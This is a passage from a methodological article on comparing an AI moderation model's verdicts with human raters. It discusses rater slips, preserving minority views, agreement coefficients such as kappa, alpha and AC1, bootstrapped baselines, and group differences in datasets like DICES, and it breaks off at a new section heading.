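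The 31% is a worst case, and it depends on an assumption about which other answers the human raters would have accepted. The existing datasets contained only forced answers, so the researchers tried a range of possibilities based on how the models behaved. They show mathematically that the usual method can pick the wrong judge, but measuring how often it does requires response sets from real raters. They also assume that all raters have the same tendencies to slip and to break ties, which is doubtful for a moderation team in which some people remove every post they are unsure about.

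The simplest remedy is a third option, such as "the rule supports either verdict", with an instruction to choose it whenever both verdicts are reasonable. The wording has to be precise, because raters may also use a plain "maybe" to mean that they are tired or haven't understood the post. In simulations by Guerdan and colleagues, one rating per item with clear instructions for such cases was as useful for choosing a judge as three ratings per item without them. Where a third option isn't possible, raters can mark every reasonable verdict. If raters have already given forced answers, the evaluator can ask for both a single verdict and every reasonable verdict on a small sample, then use it to estimate how people break ties. In the experiments, a sample of 100 ratings of each kind worked almost as well as having raters mark every reasonable verdict for all items.

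A moderator still has to remove the post or leave it up. Guerdan and colleagues would let whoever uses the model decide how to break a tie, since the right way depends on the purpose. A forum for children might remove any post that many people could reasonably read as an insult, while a forum for political debate might keep the same post if many could also reasonably read it as fair argument.

### Choosing the raters

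Before recruiting raters, the evaluator has to decide whose judgment is the standard. Ordinary users are suitable if the forum wants to enforce its community's idea of an insult. If the standard is a detailed policy, Röttger and colleagues recommend training the raters, and they note a shift in the field from untrained crowd workers to people with relevant experience. If the question is whether a remark harms its targets, the evaluator may want those targets as raters, as when Arora and colleagues asked women journalists to label harassment directed at them.

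Different groups of raters can give different answers to the same question. Röttger and colleagues cite findings that people who identify as LGBTQ+ and young adults are more likely than others to rate comments as toxic, and that annotators who aren't Black are more likely to rate African American English as toxic. A pool with few Black raters may therefore agree strongly that harmless posts in African American English are violations. A model that recognizes the dialect would then appear to diverge from human judgment in general, when it diverges only from the judgment of that pool. For this reason, Röttger and colleagues advise using a diverse group of raters even when the instructions discourage personal views.

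Who is in the pool also changes the baseline. Suppose the seven raters who called the contested posts violations are new to the forum, and the three who disagreed are longtime members used to blunt argument. A pool of ten newcomers might then have agreed on all 100 posts. A model that judged like the longtime members would match three of the ten raters on each contested post in the mixed pool, but none in the pool of newcomers. Researchers can check for this effect later if they record each rater's group.

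Lay raters from a crowdsourcing platform are the cheapest option, but they may not resemble the public. Balagopalan and colleagues warn that their Mechanical Turk workers may have varied less than a general pool would, because of the kinds of tasks common on the platform. Röttger and colleagues estimate that getting a representative distribution of opinions on a single post takes dozens or even hundreds of raters. They mention a study by Sap and colleagues that had 641 annotators but only 15 examples. Ten raters are enough to show that the reply about the economics book is contested, but not to establish whether 60% or 80% of the forum's users would call it an insult.

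### Giving people and the model the same materials

The evaluator has to make sure that the raters and the model judge from the same information. Professional moderators may have far more than the model does. In 2021 a whistleblower shared 300 pages of content guidelines used by Facebook moderators. If raters have trained on a document like that and the model's prompt contains one sentence from the public rules, much of their disagreement with the model will come from guidance it wasn't given. O'Herlihy and Català's test with r/AskReddit's rules is consistent with this, since the fuller text left fewer decisions open.

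The post needs its context too. In the rent-control thread, a rater who can scroll up might see that the remark about the economics book is a quotation. A model that receives only the reply can't know this, so "violation" might be the best verdict it could reach. An evaluator who counts that verdict as a model error is testing how someone assembled the prompt.

Raters and the model should see the same question and options, word for word, including any third option. An extra sentence asking the model to reply with a single letter probably does little harm. But "When in doubt, remove the post" is a rule for breaking ties, so raters need to see it too. Unwritten knowledge is harder to equalize. Experienced moderators remember how the team ruled on similar posts and which users have caused trouble. The evaluator can add that information to the prompt or recruit raters who don't have it.

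Identical materials don't guarantee equal attention, because people skim long guidelines or rely on memory. Röttger and colleagues recommend giving raters enough time for each item and an interface that makes the guidelines easy to consult.

Evaluators often have to use labels that someone else collected. Balagopalan and colleagues urge dataset makers to publish the exact questions they asked raters, but many have not. When the questions are unavailable, the evaluator can have new raters from the same population label a sample of the posts using the instructions given to the model. If the new labels differ from the old ones in the same way as the model's do, the model's apparent divergence probably comes from the instructions.

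## Removing human mistakes without removing minority views

Even careful raters sometimes misread a post or click the wrong button. Each slip makes that rater disagree with the others, which raises the baseline rate of human disagreement, and a high baseline can make a faulty model look acceptable. But an evaluator can't delete every unusual verdict, because some reflect carefully considered views that few people hold.

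The invented data set shows both dangers. Two raters picked at random disagree on 46.7% of the contested posts (21 of the 45 possible pairs split on each one) and on none of the clear posts, or 9.3% of all 100 posts. Suppose each rater also has a 5% chance of mistakenly flipping their verdict on each of the 80 clear posts. Two raters then disagree on a clear post when exactly one of them flips, which has a 2 × 0.05 × 0.95 = 9.5% chance, so the baseline rises from 9.3% to 16.9%.

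One hypothetical model misses seven of the 20 posts that every rater meant to call a violation, but matches the majority on every other post. A second judges all the clear posts correctly but matches the minority on five contested posts.

| Human verdicts | Two raters disagree | First model disagrees with a rater | Second model disagrees with a rater |
|---|---|---|---|
| No slips | 9.3% | 13.0% | 8.0% |
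| 5% slips on clear posts | 16.9% | 16.3% | 12.0% |
| Majority verdict only | 0% | 7.0% | 5.0% |

The first model lets gross insults through, so it should be well above the baseline. It is well above when there are no slips, but falls just below when slips are included. In the last row, the evaluator has replaced every dissenting verdict with the majority's, which makes the second model seem to diverge from people too.

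Slips also make some clear posts look contested. On average, 48 of the 80 clear posts would still be unanimous, 25 would have one dissenter, and seven would have two or more.

### Asking raters for their reasons

The VariErr data set relies on annotators to catch their own mistakes. Weber-Genzel and colleagues gave four people 500 pairs of sentences and asked whether the second sentence followed from the first, contradicted it or did neither. Annotators could choose more than one label but had to explain each one in a sentence, which produced 1,933 explanations. At least a month later, the same four people judged whether each explanation, including their own, made sense for its label, without being shown who had written it. A label counted as an error if none of the people who had given it still accepted their own explanation.

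By this test, 129 (14.7%) of the 878 different labels given to the 500 pairs were errors. Removing them raised agreement from 0.35 to 0.50 on Krippendorff's alpha, an agreement score interpreted like Fleiss' kappa. The remaining labels still averaged 1.5 per pair, so much of the variation remained. The error rate may not be typical, because the researchers drew the pairs from a collection that people had already disagreed about.

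Having annotators judge their own labels helped preserve minority views. If the researchers had instead dropped every label whose explanations the other annotators mostly rejected, they would have removed 236 labels rather than 129. Of the 153 "neutral" explanations that failed either test, 92 were minority views that failed only because of the other annotators, while their writers still stood by them.

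Self-review can also discard labels that may be defensible. One pair matched a statement that newspaper inserts "might be as low as 5 or 6 cents per piece" with the claim that they can cost as much as $5. An annotator marked this as a contradiction and later withdrew the label, so it counts as an error, even though two of the other three annotators thought the explanation for it made sense. Annotators also saw everyone's explanations during the review, so some may have given in to the majority. A forum could reduce this risk by having raters reconsider their own reasons before they see anyone else's.

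Each annotator spent about 41 hours on the two rounds, which makes automatic error detection attractive. Weber-Genzel and colleagues used several methods to rank the 878 labels from most to least suspicious, then counted how many of the top 100 were errors.

| Method | Errors among the 100 most suspicious labels |
|---|---|
| Random order | about 15 |
| Best method based on how a small model learns the labels | about 24 |
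| GPT-4, reading the explanations | 46 |
| Counting how many of the four annotators gave the label | 42 |
| Judgments of the other annotators | 47 |

GPT-4 nearly matched the other annotators on this measure but did worse over the whole ranking. It dates from 2023, and newer models may do better. Even so, someone still stood by more than half of the labels that each method ranked as most suspicious. Detectors are therefore more useful for choosing which verdicts to review than for choosing which to delete. A language model used as the detector may also share the tested model's misreadings and flag the people who were right.

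### Asking the same question again

An evaluator can also look for slips by asking raters about the same posts again. If random slips were the only source of disagreement, one person asked twice would contradict themselves as often as two people contradict each other. In the invented data, raters contradict themselves on 9.5% of the clear posts. If they always repeat their verdicts on the contested posts, they contradict themselves on 7.6% of all posts. Subtracting this from the observed baseline of 16.9% gives the original 9.3%, without anyone having to decide which verdicts were slips. The subtraction is exact only because the contested verdicts contain no slips. If raters slipped on those posts too, the result would be somewhat low. The evaluator also has to correct the model's disagreement rate, since the raters' slips raise it too.

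Real raters contradict themselves far more often. In *Consistency is Key*, Abercrombie, Dinkar and colleagues (2023) had 16 crowd workers label 50 items for each of four tasks, then repeat the work two weeks later. Workers gave the same answer 74.2% of the time. When judging whether texts were offensive, they repeated their own earlier answers 74.4% of the time and agreed with one another 68.3% of the time. By the same subtraction, lasting differences between people account for only about six of the 32 points of disagreement. The researchers had picked texts on which earlier annotators disagreed, so these agreement rates are probably lower than a forum would see on ordinary posts.

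A rater who changes an answer hasn't necessarily made a mistake, since someone who finds both verdicts reasonable may pick a different one each time. Shvets (2026), in *Boundaries Agree, Labels Do Not*, had one expert divide three Sumerian myths into segments and label each segment's role in the story, then repeat this twice over several months. The expert divided the texts in much the same places but often changed the labels. In two of the myths the changes followed a pattern: the same role often started one step earlier or later. Carelessness is unlikely to produce such a regular shift. But the evidence comes from one person, and Shvets designed the test after noticing the pattern.

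Abercrombie and colleagues hoped to explain why people disagree by combining agreement between raters with each rater's agreement with their own earlier answers. If raters repeat their own answers but differ from one another, they probably hold different views. If they also contradict themselves, the item may be ambiguous or the work poor. The idea is plausible, but it failed its first test: two researchers classified the items as subjective, ambiguous or straightforward, and their classifications did not predict either kind of agreement. The researchers also struggled to agree with each other, so their classifications may be as much to blame for the result as the idea is.

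Raters may remember their first answer if they are asked the same question again too soon. Repetition also costs money, and *Aligning Intraobserver Agreement by Transitivity* (2020) cites a warning that it can make raters more careless or lower their standards as they tire. A cheaper approach is to hide a few repeats in the normal workload. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026), raters scored how similar pairs of texts were on a five-point scale, and some pairs came back later in reverse order. No repeated score differed from the original by more than one point, although agreement between raters about similarity of meaning was low (an alpha of 0.33). This suggests that each rater applied a consistent standard but that standards differed between raters.

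The same study included pairs of identical texts to check whether raters were paying attention. A forum could check its raters with posts that leave no room for opinion, such as obvious abuse. A rater who repeatedly accepts these posts is probably not reading them, whatever their view of sarcasm.

### Estimating stable opinions

In *The Disagreement Deconvolution*, Gordon, Zhou and colleagues (2021) use repeated answers to correct the label distribution. They aim to recover each person's *primary label*, the one that person would give most often if they judged the same post many times, attentively and without remembering earlier answers.

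The first step is to estimate the probability *p* that a person departs from their primary label. Someone asked twice contradicts themselves when exactly one of the two answers is a departure, so the rate of self-contradiction is *r* = 2*p*(1 − *p*). The smaller solution is *p* = (1 − √(1 − 2*r*))/2. For the clear posts in the invented data, *r* is 9.5%, and the formula correctly gives *p* = 5%.

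The second step is to correct the shares. With two possible verdicts, an observed share *s* becomes (*s* − *p*)/(1 − 2*p*), and any negative result becomes zero. The evaluator then scores the model against the corrected distribution rather than the majority vote.

Gordon and colleagues applied this to Jigsaw, a collection of 1.8 million online comments rated for toxicity, with about 100,000 repeated ratings. They measured performance with ROC AUC, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The best published model had scored 0.95 against the usual aggregated labels. Against people's estimated primary labels, even an ideal classifier that always gave the majority verdict would score only 0.73. A real classifier they trained fell from 0.97 to 0.73.

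Most of that drop comes from scoring against individuals instead of a majority vote. The ideal classifier scored 0.70 against individual labels with no slips removed, so correcting for slips raised its score. On an image recognition task, the same correction changed accuracy only from 90.1% to 91.1%.

Gordon and colleagues checked the method on 2,662 cases in which someone had rated the same comment at least three times, taking that person's most common answer as the primary label. Correcting a single answer per person brought measured accuracy 27% closer to the figure based on those primary labels, and ROC AUC 36% closer, which improved both measures but left most of the gap.

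The correction can shrink or erase small minorities. At Jigsaw's average departure rate of 12.2%, a 30% minority shrinks to 24%, and a lone dissenter among ten disappears. Gordon and colleagues reduce this problem by estimating separate rates for comments with different levels of disagreement, since people contradict themselves less on clear cases. But the correction still adjusts only shares, so it can't distinguish considered dissent from a slip on the same kind of post.

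When a data set has no repeated answers, the researchers estimate the departure rate by predicting each person's labels from those of similar people. They acknowledge that this works poorly for someone who consistently holds a view no group shares.

### Statistical models of raters

Other methods use the pattern of each rater's verdicts across many posts. The classic one is a model Dawid and Skene published in 1979. It starts with provisional answers, such as the majority vote, and uses them to estimate how often each rater misses a violation or reports one that isn't there. It then works out the answers again, giving more weight to the raters who seem reliable, and repeats these steps until the results settle.

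This works well if every post has one right answer and most raters usually find it. But suppose the same three raters dissent on all 20 contested posts because they have a narrower idea of an insult. The model follows the majority and labels those posts violations, which brings the total to 40, and estimates that the three raters missed half of them. It then gives their "no violation" verdicts less weight, although they applied their own standard perfectly.

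Ivey, Gauch and Jurgens (2025) try to avoid this in *NUTMEG* by using information about raters' backgrounds. Their model lets each group have its own right answer for each post. In the model, each rater either gives their group's answer or, with a probability that varies by rater, answers without regard to it. They fit the model by finding the group answers and individual probabilities that best explain the labels. If the three dissenters were longtime members and the other seven were newcomers, the best fit could be one in which both groups answered carefully and disagreed about what counts as an insult.

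In simulations, Dawid and Skene's model and four other standard methods became less accurate about the minority's views as the groups diverged, while NUTMEG recovered most of those views. Its estimates of raters' reliability correlated at 0.81 with the true values, compared with 0.58 for MACE, a similar but older model. However, the simulations favored NUTMEG because everyone in a group shared one opinion on each item, as NUTMEG assumes. Small groups also needed many more labels. With 30% of raters in the minority, five labels per item gave 92% accuracy on the minority's views, but with only 10%, more than 15 would have been needed.

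Results on real data were mixed. Ivey and colleagues grouped raters by gender, age, race or education and trained models to predict each group's judgments. Cleaning the labels with NUTMEG improved predictions for politeness but made no significant difference for offensiveness, which is closer to the forum's rule. Demographic groups may be the wrong way to divide raters when the question is offensiveness. Years spent on a forum where blunt argument is normal could matter more than a rater's age.

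Chew and colleagues' broader measurement framework separates differences in what raters believe the right answer is, the difficulty of a case, a rater's lasting bias, and the noise of a particular session. They applied it to the VariErr data with regression models that estimate how much each source contributes.

The results depended on what counted as an error. When the researchers counted every departure from the consensus, differences between items mattered more than differences between annotators. When they counted only labels that annotators later rejected themselves, differences between annotators mattered a lot and differences between items hardly mattered. Ambiguous items had nine times the odds of a departure from consensus, but lower odds of a label that the annotator later rejected. The ninefold figure is partly circular, because the researchers used the annotations to decide which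 items were ambiguous. Still, annotators seem to have stood by much of their dissent on ambiguous items.

In data from only four people, Chew and colleagues also found that some pairs of annotators accepted each other's reasoning more often than their general strictness would predict. These pairs could have shared an interpretation, but they could also have shared a bad habit or had the same training. Chew and colleagues call such patterns evidence toward human label variation rather than proof of it.

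### The lone dissenter

The main objection to all these methods is that a thoughtful dissenter and a careless rater can give a post the same label. Suppose nine raters accept a post and the tenth marks it as a violation after recognizing a regional slur that the others don't know. In the data with slips, about 25 clear posts have the same nine-to-one split because someone clicked the wrong button. A majority vote would discard the informed judgment along with the slips.

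Asking raters the same questions again removes most of the slips. The 800 verdicts on clear posts contain about 40 slips, and raters with a 5% chance of slipping would repeat only about two of them. The rater who knows the slur would give the same answer again. The evaluator could re-ask only about minority verdicts. This would take about 100 questions instead of 1,000, but raters might guess that they were being corrected, and slips that matched the majority would go unnoticed. Re-asking about some majority verdicts as well helps with both problems. Repetition won't reveal a lasting misunderstanding, though, such as a rater's belief that the rule bans all swearing.

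Raters' reasons can reveal that kind of mistake. Someone can check the claim "this word is a slur where I live", and "the rule bans swearing" may conflict with the rule's text. A reason such as "mocking someone's knowledge is insulting" contradicts neither the post nor the rule, so the verdict should stay even if nobody else agrees. The evaluator should remove a verdict only if the rater withdraws it or the reason rests on a demonstrable mistake. A weak explanation alone isn't enough to remove a verdict, because some raters explain themselves badly.

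Group information helps only when others in the dissenter's group also dissent. If several raters from the same region mark the post, NUTMEG can detect a shared view, but if only one does, it has little evidence to tell that person's knowledge from carelessness. If the other raters in the group don't know the slur, their verdicts count as evidence against the rater who recognized it.

Some verdicts will remain unresolved, perhaps because the rater has left or gave no reason. The evaluator can then calculate the results with and without them. Suppose ten clear posts each have one unexplained dissenter, and the first model sides with the majority on all ten. With those verdicts included, the baseline is 11.3% and the model disagrees with raters on 14% of posts; excluding them lowers the figures to 9.3% and 13%. The model's disagreement rate exceeds the baseline either way, so the evaluator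 can report excess divergence without deciding whether the ten dissenters were careless.

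## Measuring how far people disagree with one another

After removing the slips, an evaluator can measure the remaining disagreement. The simplest measure is *pairwise agreement*, the share of rater pairs who gave a post the same verdict, averaged over the posts. Subtracting this average from 100% gives the human baseline.

Take the reply about the economics book, which seven raters called a violation and three did not. Ten raters form 45 pairs. The seven form 21 pairs that agree and the three form another 3, so 24 of the 45 pairs agree, or 53.3%. In general, if *v* of *n* raters answer "violation", agreement on the post is

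[*v*(*v* − 1) + (*n* − *v*)(*n* − *v* − 1)] / [*n*(*n* − 1)].

Every pair agrees on the 80 clear posts, so average agreement is (80 × 100% + 20 × 53.3%) / 100 = 90.7%, and baseline disagreement is again 9.3%.

### Correcting for chance

People can agree by chance, even without reading the posts. In the invented data, 340 of the 1,000 verdicts are "violation". Two people who answered at random at that rate would both say "violation" on 0.34² = 11.6% of posts and both say "no violation" on 0.66² = 43.6%, so they would agree on 55.1% of posts. Chance-corrected coefficients measure how much observed agreement exceeds chance agreement, as a fraction of the gap between chance and perfect agreement. With observed agreement *A* and chance agreement *C*, the score is (*A* − *C*) / (1 − *C*), which here is (0.907 − 0.551) / (1 − 0.551) = 0.79.

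The coefficients differ mainly in how they calculate *C*. Cohen's kappa is for two raters and uses each rater's own rate of "violation" verdicts, *p*₁ and *p*₂, so *C* = *p*₁*p*₂ + (1 − *p*₁)(1 − *p*₂). Suppose the same three raters dissent on all 20 contested posts. Each of them reports 20 violations, and each of the other seven reports 40. A dissenter and a majority rater agree on 80 posts. Their chance agreement is 0.2 × 0.4 + 0.8 × 0.6 = 56%, so their kappa is 0.55. Two raters from the same side always agree, so their kappa is 1.

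Fleiss' kappa works for any number of raters. It averages agreement over all pairs and computes *C* from the pooled verdicts, as in the calculation that gave 0.79. For the dissenter and the majority rater alone, pooling would give 0.52 instead of 0.55. *Multi-Label Agreement* (2026) warns against calling the pooled version Cohen's kappa, because the two statistics make different assumptions about the raters.

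Unlike Fleiss' kappa, Krippendorff's alpha doesn't need the same number of labels for every post. It uses whatever pairs of labels each post has and drops only posts with a single label. Its formula is 1 − *D*ₒ/*D*ₑ, where *D*ₒ is observed disagreement and *D*ₑ is the disagreement expected by chance. In the invented data, *D*ₒ is 0.093 and *D*ₑ is 2 × 340 × 660 / (1,000 × 999) = 0.449, so alpha is also 0.79. The 999 appears because alpha doesn't pair a verdict with itself. For two raters, alpha is closer to Fleiss' kappa than to Cohen's because it pools the raters' verdicts, although *Counting on Consensus* (James, 2026), a guide to these measures, equates it with Cohen's.

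Some forms have ordered answers. If a forum places "the rule supports either verdict" between "no violation" and "violation", a disagreement between neighboring answers matters less than one between the extremes. Alpha can account for this by using a distance between answers. With squared distances, two opposite verdicts count four times as much as a "violation" paired with the middle answer. Weighted kappa gives similar partial credit for two raters. Artstein and Poesio argue in *Inter-Coder Agreement for Computational Linguistics* that weighted coefficients may suit many labelling tasks better, but that their values are even harder to interpret.

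| Design | Coefficient | Value in the invented data |
|---|---|---|
| Two raters label every post | Cohen's kappa | 0.55 or 1, depending on the pair |
| Many raters, equal numbers of labels per post | Fleiss' kappa | 0.79 |
| Some labels missing | Krippendorff's alpha | 0.79 |
| Ordered answers | Weighted kappa (two raters) or alpha with distances | Unchanged, since there are only two verdicts |

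### When violations are rare

If the forum replaces the 20 obvious insults in the data set with 20 obviously harmless posts, the raters still split on the same contested posts, and pairwise agreement stays at 90.7%. But the share of "violation" verdicts falls from 34% to 14%, chance agreement rises from 55.1% to 75.9%, and kappa drops from 0.79 to 0.61.

The effect can be much larger. Here two raters label 100 posts on each of two forums.

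| | Violations common | Violations rare |
|---|---|---|
| Both answer "violation" | 46 | 2 |
| Both answer "no violation" | 46 | 90 |
| Only the first rater answers "violation" | 4 | 4 |
| Only the second rater answers "violation" | 4 | 4 |
| **Agreement** | **92%** | **92%** |
| **Chance agreement** | **50%** | **88.7%** |
| **Cohen's kappa** | **0.84** | **0.29** |

Statisticians call this the kappa paradox, and it is common in practice. Nakamura and colleagues had four tasks with raw agreement above 85% and alpha below 0.45. But the low score is not just an artifact. On the forum where violations are rare, when one rater sees a violation, the other agrees only two times out of six, compared with 46 out of 50 on the other forum. The first forum's high raw agreement comes almost entirely from 90 posts that neither rater found objectionable.

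Gwet's AC1 is a popular alternative that stays high in such cases. It has the same form as kappa but calculates chance agreement as the sum of *p*(1 − *p*) over the possible verdicts, divided by the number of verdicts minus one, where *p* is the share of labels with that verdict. With two verdicts this is 2*p*(1 − *p*), and *High Agreement and High Prevalence* notes that it can never exceed 0.5. As one verdict becomes rare, kappa's chance agreement climbs toward 100% while AC1's falls toward zero. On the forum with rare violations, AC1's chance agreement is 11.3%, which gives an AC1 of 0.91. In the original invented data, AC1 is 0.83.

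Real data can show an equally large gap. The annotators in *Rubric-Calibrated Preferences* (2026) answered "yes" to one question in only 11.8% of cases. Their kappa was 0.411 and their AC1 was 0.846, both corresponding to raw agreement of about 88%.

*Multi-Label Agreement* cites simulations in which AC1 often varied less from sample to sample than several versions of kappa, which is useful when samples are small. It also cites Vach and Gerke's warning that replacing kappa with AC1 changes the underlying model of chance and doesn't repair kappa.

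That difference matters for testing a language model. A model that answers "no violation" to every post on the forum with rare violations would agree with each rater on 94% of posts, while the raters agree with each other on only 92%. Its AC1 would also be higher than the human baseline, at 0.94 against 0.91, but its Cohen's kappa would be zero. When violations are rare, an evaluator should therefore report kappa or alpha next to raw agreement, and also how often raters agree on the posts that at least one of them flagged (here 2 out of 10).

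### Why "substantial agreement" settles nothing

Researchers often translate these scores into words. In the best-known scheme, by Landis and Koch, a kappa from 0.61 to 0.80 is "substantial" agreement and anything higher is "almost perfect". *Homogeneity score test of AC1 statistics and estimation of common AC1* notes that Landis and Koch acknowledged the boundaries were arbitrary. On the same verdicts, the invented raters have "substantial" agreement by kappa and "almost perfect" agreement by AC1. *Some common statistical methods for assessing rater agreement in radiological studies* considers it inappropriate to apply the bands to AC1, because its values aren't comparable with kappa's.

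Even for kappa, an evaluator can't tell from labels such as "fair" or "substantial" whether a model disagrees with people more than they disagree with one another. In public data sets that Resnick and colleagues collected, kappa between people ranged from 0.09 to 0.94. If raters have a kappa of only 0.40 with one another, a model that also has 0.40 with them disagrees no more than they do, although 0.40 is labeled "fair". If raters have 0.90, a model with a "substantial" 0.75 agrees with them much less than they agree with one another.

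### How uncertain the baseline is

A different 100 posts or a different ten people would have given a baseline other than 9.3%. *Bootstrapping* estimates how much the baseline would vary. The evaluator draws 100 posts at random from the data set, allowing repeats, recalculates the baseline, and does this thousands of times. A draw usually contains between 12 and 28 contested posts, which puts the baseline between about 6% and 13%.

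This covers only the choice of posts. The effect of the choice of raters depends on whether the same people dissent each time. Suppose that on each contested post 30% of the forum's users would answer "no violation". If these are different people each time, chance differences largely average out over 20 posts, and the baseline has a standard deviation of only 0.6 points across pools of ten raters. If they are always the same people, the standard deviation is 2.6 points. A pool that includes one of them has a baseline of 4%, while a pool with five has 11.1%. About one pool in seven would include at most one of these dissenters.

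The evaluator therefore has to resample whole raters, keeping each person's verdicts together. Pandita, Welty and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling*, tested how much this matters. One of their sources was the 350 chatbot conversations in *DICES Dataset* (Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues, 2023), all rated for safety by the same people. They simulated one model whose answers followed the human ratings and another whose answers were partly random, then checked whether a statistical test could distinguish them.

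With 5,000 ratings, drawing new raters for each conversation gave a p-value of 0.019 for the difference in accuracy. (A p-value is the probability of a difference at least as large as the one observed if there were no real difference.) Keeping the same raters across conversations raised it to 0.045, close to the usual 0.05 limit. For social media comments that people had labelled in batches of 20, accounting for the batches raised the number of ratings needed to detect a difference in accuracy from 500 to 2,500. A test that ignores how ratings are grouped can make a chance difference between a model and people look like excess divergence.

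Leaving out each rater in turn is a quick check for a small pool. In the invented data with three constant dissenters, the baseline rises to 10% without one of the majority and falls to 7.8% without one of the dissenters. In *Rubric-Calibrated Preferences*, alpha for one set of grades was 0.571 and stayed between 0.554 and 0.581 whichever annotator the researchers left out. Such a narrow range means no single person drives the result, but it can't show what result a completely different pool would have given.

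### More raters or more posts

Suppose the forum can pay for 1,000 verdicts. It could have ten people rate each of 100 posts, or two people rate each of 500. If the dissenters vary from post to post, the second plan measures the average baseline more precisely because it covers more posts. Its standard error is about 1.2 points, compared with 1.8 for the first plan. But the forum would have to change the pair regularly. If the same two people rated everything and dissent were a stable trait, the measured baseline would be around 0% or 20%, depending on whom the forum hired.

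With two raters per post, an evaluator also learns little about individual posts. The raters would disagree on only 42% of the contested posts, and their disagreement would look the same whether 10% or 50% of users dissent. An evaluator who wants to compare the model with people separately on clear and contested posts needs more raters per post.

Studies of how to compare two models reach a similar conclusion. *Forest vs Tree* (Pandita, Korn and colleagues, 2025) used simulations based on five data sets and found that, for every one, 1,000 ratings or fewer were enough to tell two models apart on at least one measure. The smallest sufficient sample almost always had more than ten raters per case. *Building better AI benchmarks* (Korn and Welty, 2026) reports that adding cases generally helps more when models are scored against the majority vote, while adding raters helps more when the full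 range of opinion matters. *How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?* (Homan, Korn and colleagues, 2024) found even five to ten ratings per case too few for many common measures. With 1,000 cases, detecting a difference in average error took at least 25 raters per case. These numbers depend on how different the simulated models were, so they aren't general minimums.

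*Finding Replicable Human Evaluations via Stable Ranking Probability* (2024), by contrast, reports that rankings of systems were consistently more stable when people rated each document once than when they rated half as many documents twice. One rating per document is therefore a good choice for someone who only wants to know which system is better, but it provides no human baseline for how far people disagree about a post.

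### Contested posts that look clear

If one person in ten would dissent on a post, three raters will all give the same verdict 73% of the time (0.9³), and ten raters will do so 35% of the time (0.9¹⁰). It takes 29 raters to bring the figure below 5%. Larger minorities are also easy to miss. Of the 120 ways to choose three of the ten invented raters, 36 give a unanimous verdict on a post that splits the ten seven to three. A forum that used only three of them would therefore mistake about six of its 20 contested posts for clear ones.

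*The Reasonable Effectiveness of Diverse Evaluation Data* (2023), a study of chatbot safety, found similar numbers of "safe" and "unsafe" votes on about a quarter of the conversations. It warned that the usual three to five raters could easily miss this level of disagreement.

The share of unanimous cases depends on the size of the panel. *SemEval-2023 Task 11* (Leonardelli, Uma and colleagues, 2023) lists full agreement on 65% of Arabic tweets judged for sexism by three people and on 69% of English tweets judged for hate speech by six. The Arabic figure would probably be lower with six people. Average pairwise agreement doesn't have this problem, because adding raters at random doesn't change how likely any two of them are to disagree. Small panels mainly distort the division into clear and contested cases, so some of the model's disagreements on "clear" posts will be on posts that would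 have divided a larger panel.

### Disagreement between groups

An average baseline can hide who disagrees with whom. Suppose again that the three constant dissenters are longtime members and the other seven raters are newcomers. Raters in the same group never disagree, but a longtime member and a newcomer disagree on 20% of posts. No pair disagrees at the average baseline rate of 9.3%.

The English tweets in Leonardelli and colleagues' collection are about immigration and Brexit. Three Muslim immigrants in the UK and a control group of three other people judged them. Whenever all of one group disagreed with all of the other, the immigrants saw hate speech and the control group did not. If the disagreement were random, the control group would sometimes be the one that saw hate speech.

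*GRASP* (Prabhakaran, Homan and colleagues, 2023) offers a way to measure such patterns. The *group association index* is alpha among the members of a group divided by *cross-replication reliability*, a similar score that uses only pairs of one member and one outsider. A value near 1 means that members agree with outsiders about as much as with one another, and a higher value suggests a shared view. For the longtime members, alpha is 1 and the cross-group score is 1 − 0.20/0.44 = 0.55, where 0.44 is the disagreement expected by chance between people who report 20 and 40 violations. The index is therefore 1.83. If dissent were unrelated to length of membership, we would expect a value close to 1.

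To check whether a high index could be due to chance, Prabhakaran and colleagues randomly reassign the demographic profiles among the raters, recalculate the index and count how often it is as extreme as the original. In the invented data, there are 120 ways to choose three "longtime members" from ten raters, and only one selects the three dissenters, so random assignment would produce this split less than 1% of the time. The test works only if the forum chose the groups before looking at the verdicts, because anyone can create a perfect divide by grouping raters according to how they voted.

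They applied the method to the DICES conversations, in which people had tried to provoke a chatbot into unsafe replies. Aroyo and colleagues recruited 123 people in the United States, aiming for equal numbers in each combination of three age groups and four racial or ethnic groups. Each person answered 16 safety questions about every conversation, and a "yes" to any of them counted as an overall rating of "unsafe". The researchers removed 19 raters for poor-quality work, such as rushing. The remaining 104 gave 36,400 overall ratings: just over 60% were "safe", 33% "unsafe" and 6% "unsure". Because everyone rated every conversation, differences between groups can't come from differences in what they read.

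Neither age nor gender alone made a significant difference, but some combinations of race and gender stood out.

| Group | Raters | Agreement within the group | Agreement with outsiders | Group association index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White men | 9 | 0.218 | 0.173 | 1.262 |
| Latine women | 12 | 0.238 | 0.199 | 1.196 |
| Black women | 16 | 0.213 | 0.188 | 1.130 |
| White women | 16 | 0.114 | 0.152 | 0.752 |
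| Asian women | 9 | 0.073 | 0.134 | 0.540 |

All five indexes are significant at the usual 5% level, but when researchers test many groups, some will pass by chance. After a correction for this, only the index for White men remained significant. Prabhakaran and colleagues attribute the men's cohesion to their strong preference for "safe", which the men chose over "unsafe" by nearly three to one. This result comes from nine men, so another nine might differ. Asian women agreed with outsiders more than with one another, so a view shared among Asian women doesn't explain the disagreement between these raters.

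The table also shows that race and gender explain little of the disagreement. If they explained most of it, agreement within groups would be high, as it is among the invented longtime members, but it never exceeds 0.24. Agreement may look this low partly because alpha overcorrects for the uneven split between "safe" and "unsafe", as Prabhakaran and colleagues suggest, and their other measures gave much higher agreement. Still, most of the disagreement in DICES seems to be between people of the same race and gender. An evaluator who calculated a separate baseline for each group would find that people in most groups disagree about as much as the whole pool does.

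Results differ between tasks. When more than 4,000 people from 21 countries rated social media posts for offensiveness, the same method gave significant indexes for several world regions, including 1.307 for North America and 1.361 for sub-Saharan Africa. A forum with international members therefore has more reason to record where its raters live than the DICES results suggest.

People with different training can also disagree. Trust and safety experts also labelled the DICES conversations, and their labels differed from the crowd's majority verdict on 34% of them. In 30% of the conversations the experts saw a problem and the crowd did not, while the reverse happened in 4%. A model that judged exactly like the experts would look far too strict to an evaluator who had only the crowd's labels.

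## Testing a model's single verdicts against raters

Once a forum knows how often its raters disagree, it can check whether the model disagrees with them more often. Suppose a model answers "violation" on all 20 contested posts in the invented data set, as most raters do, but accepts three of the 20 obvious insults that all ten raters flagged. It gets every other post right.

### Comparing like with like

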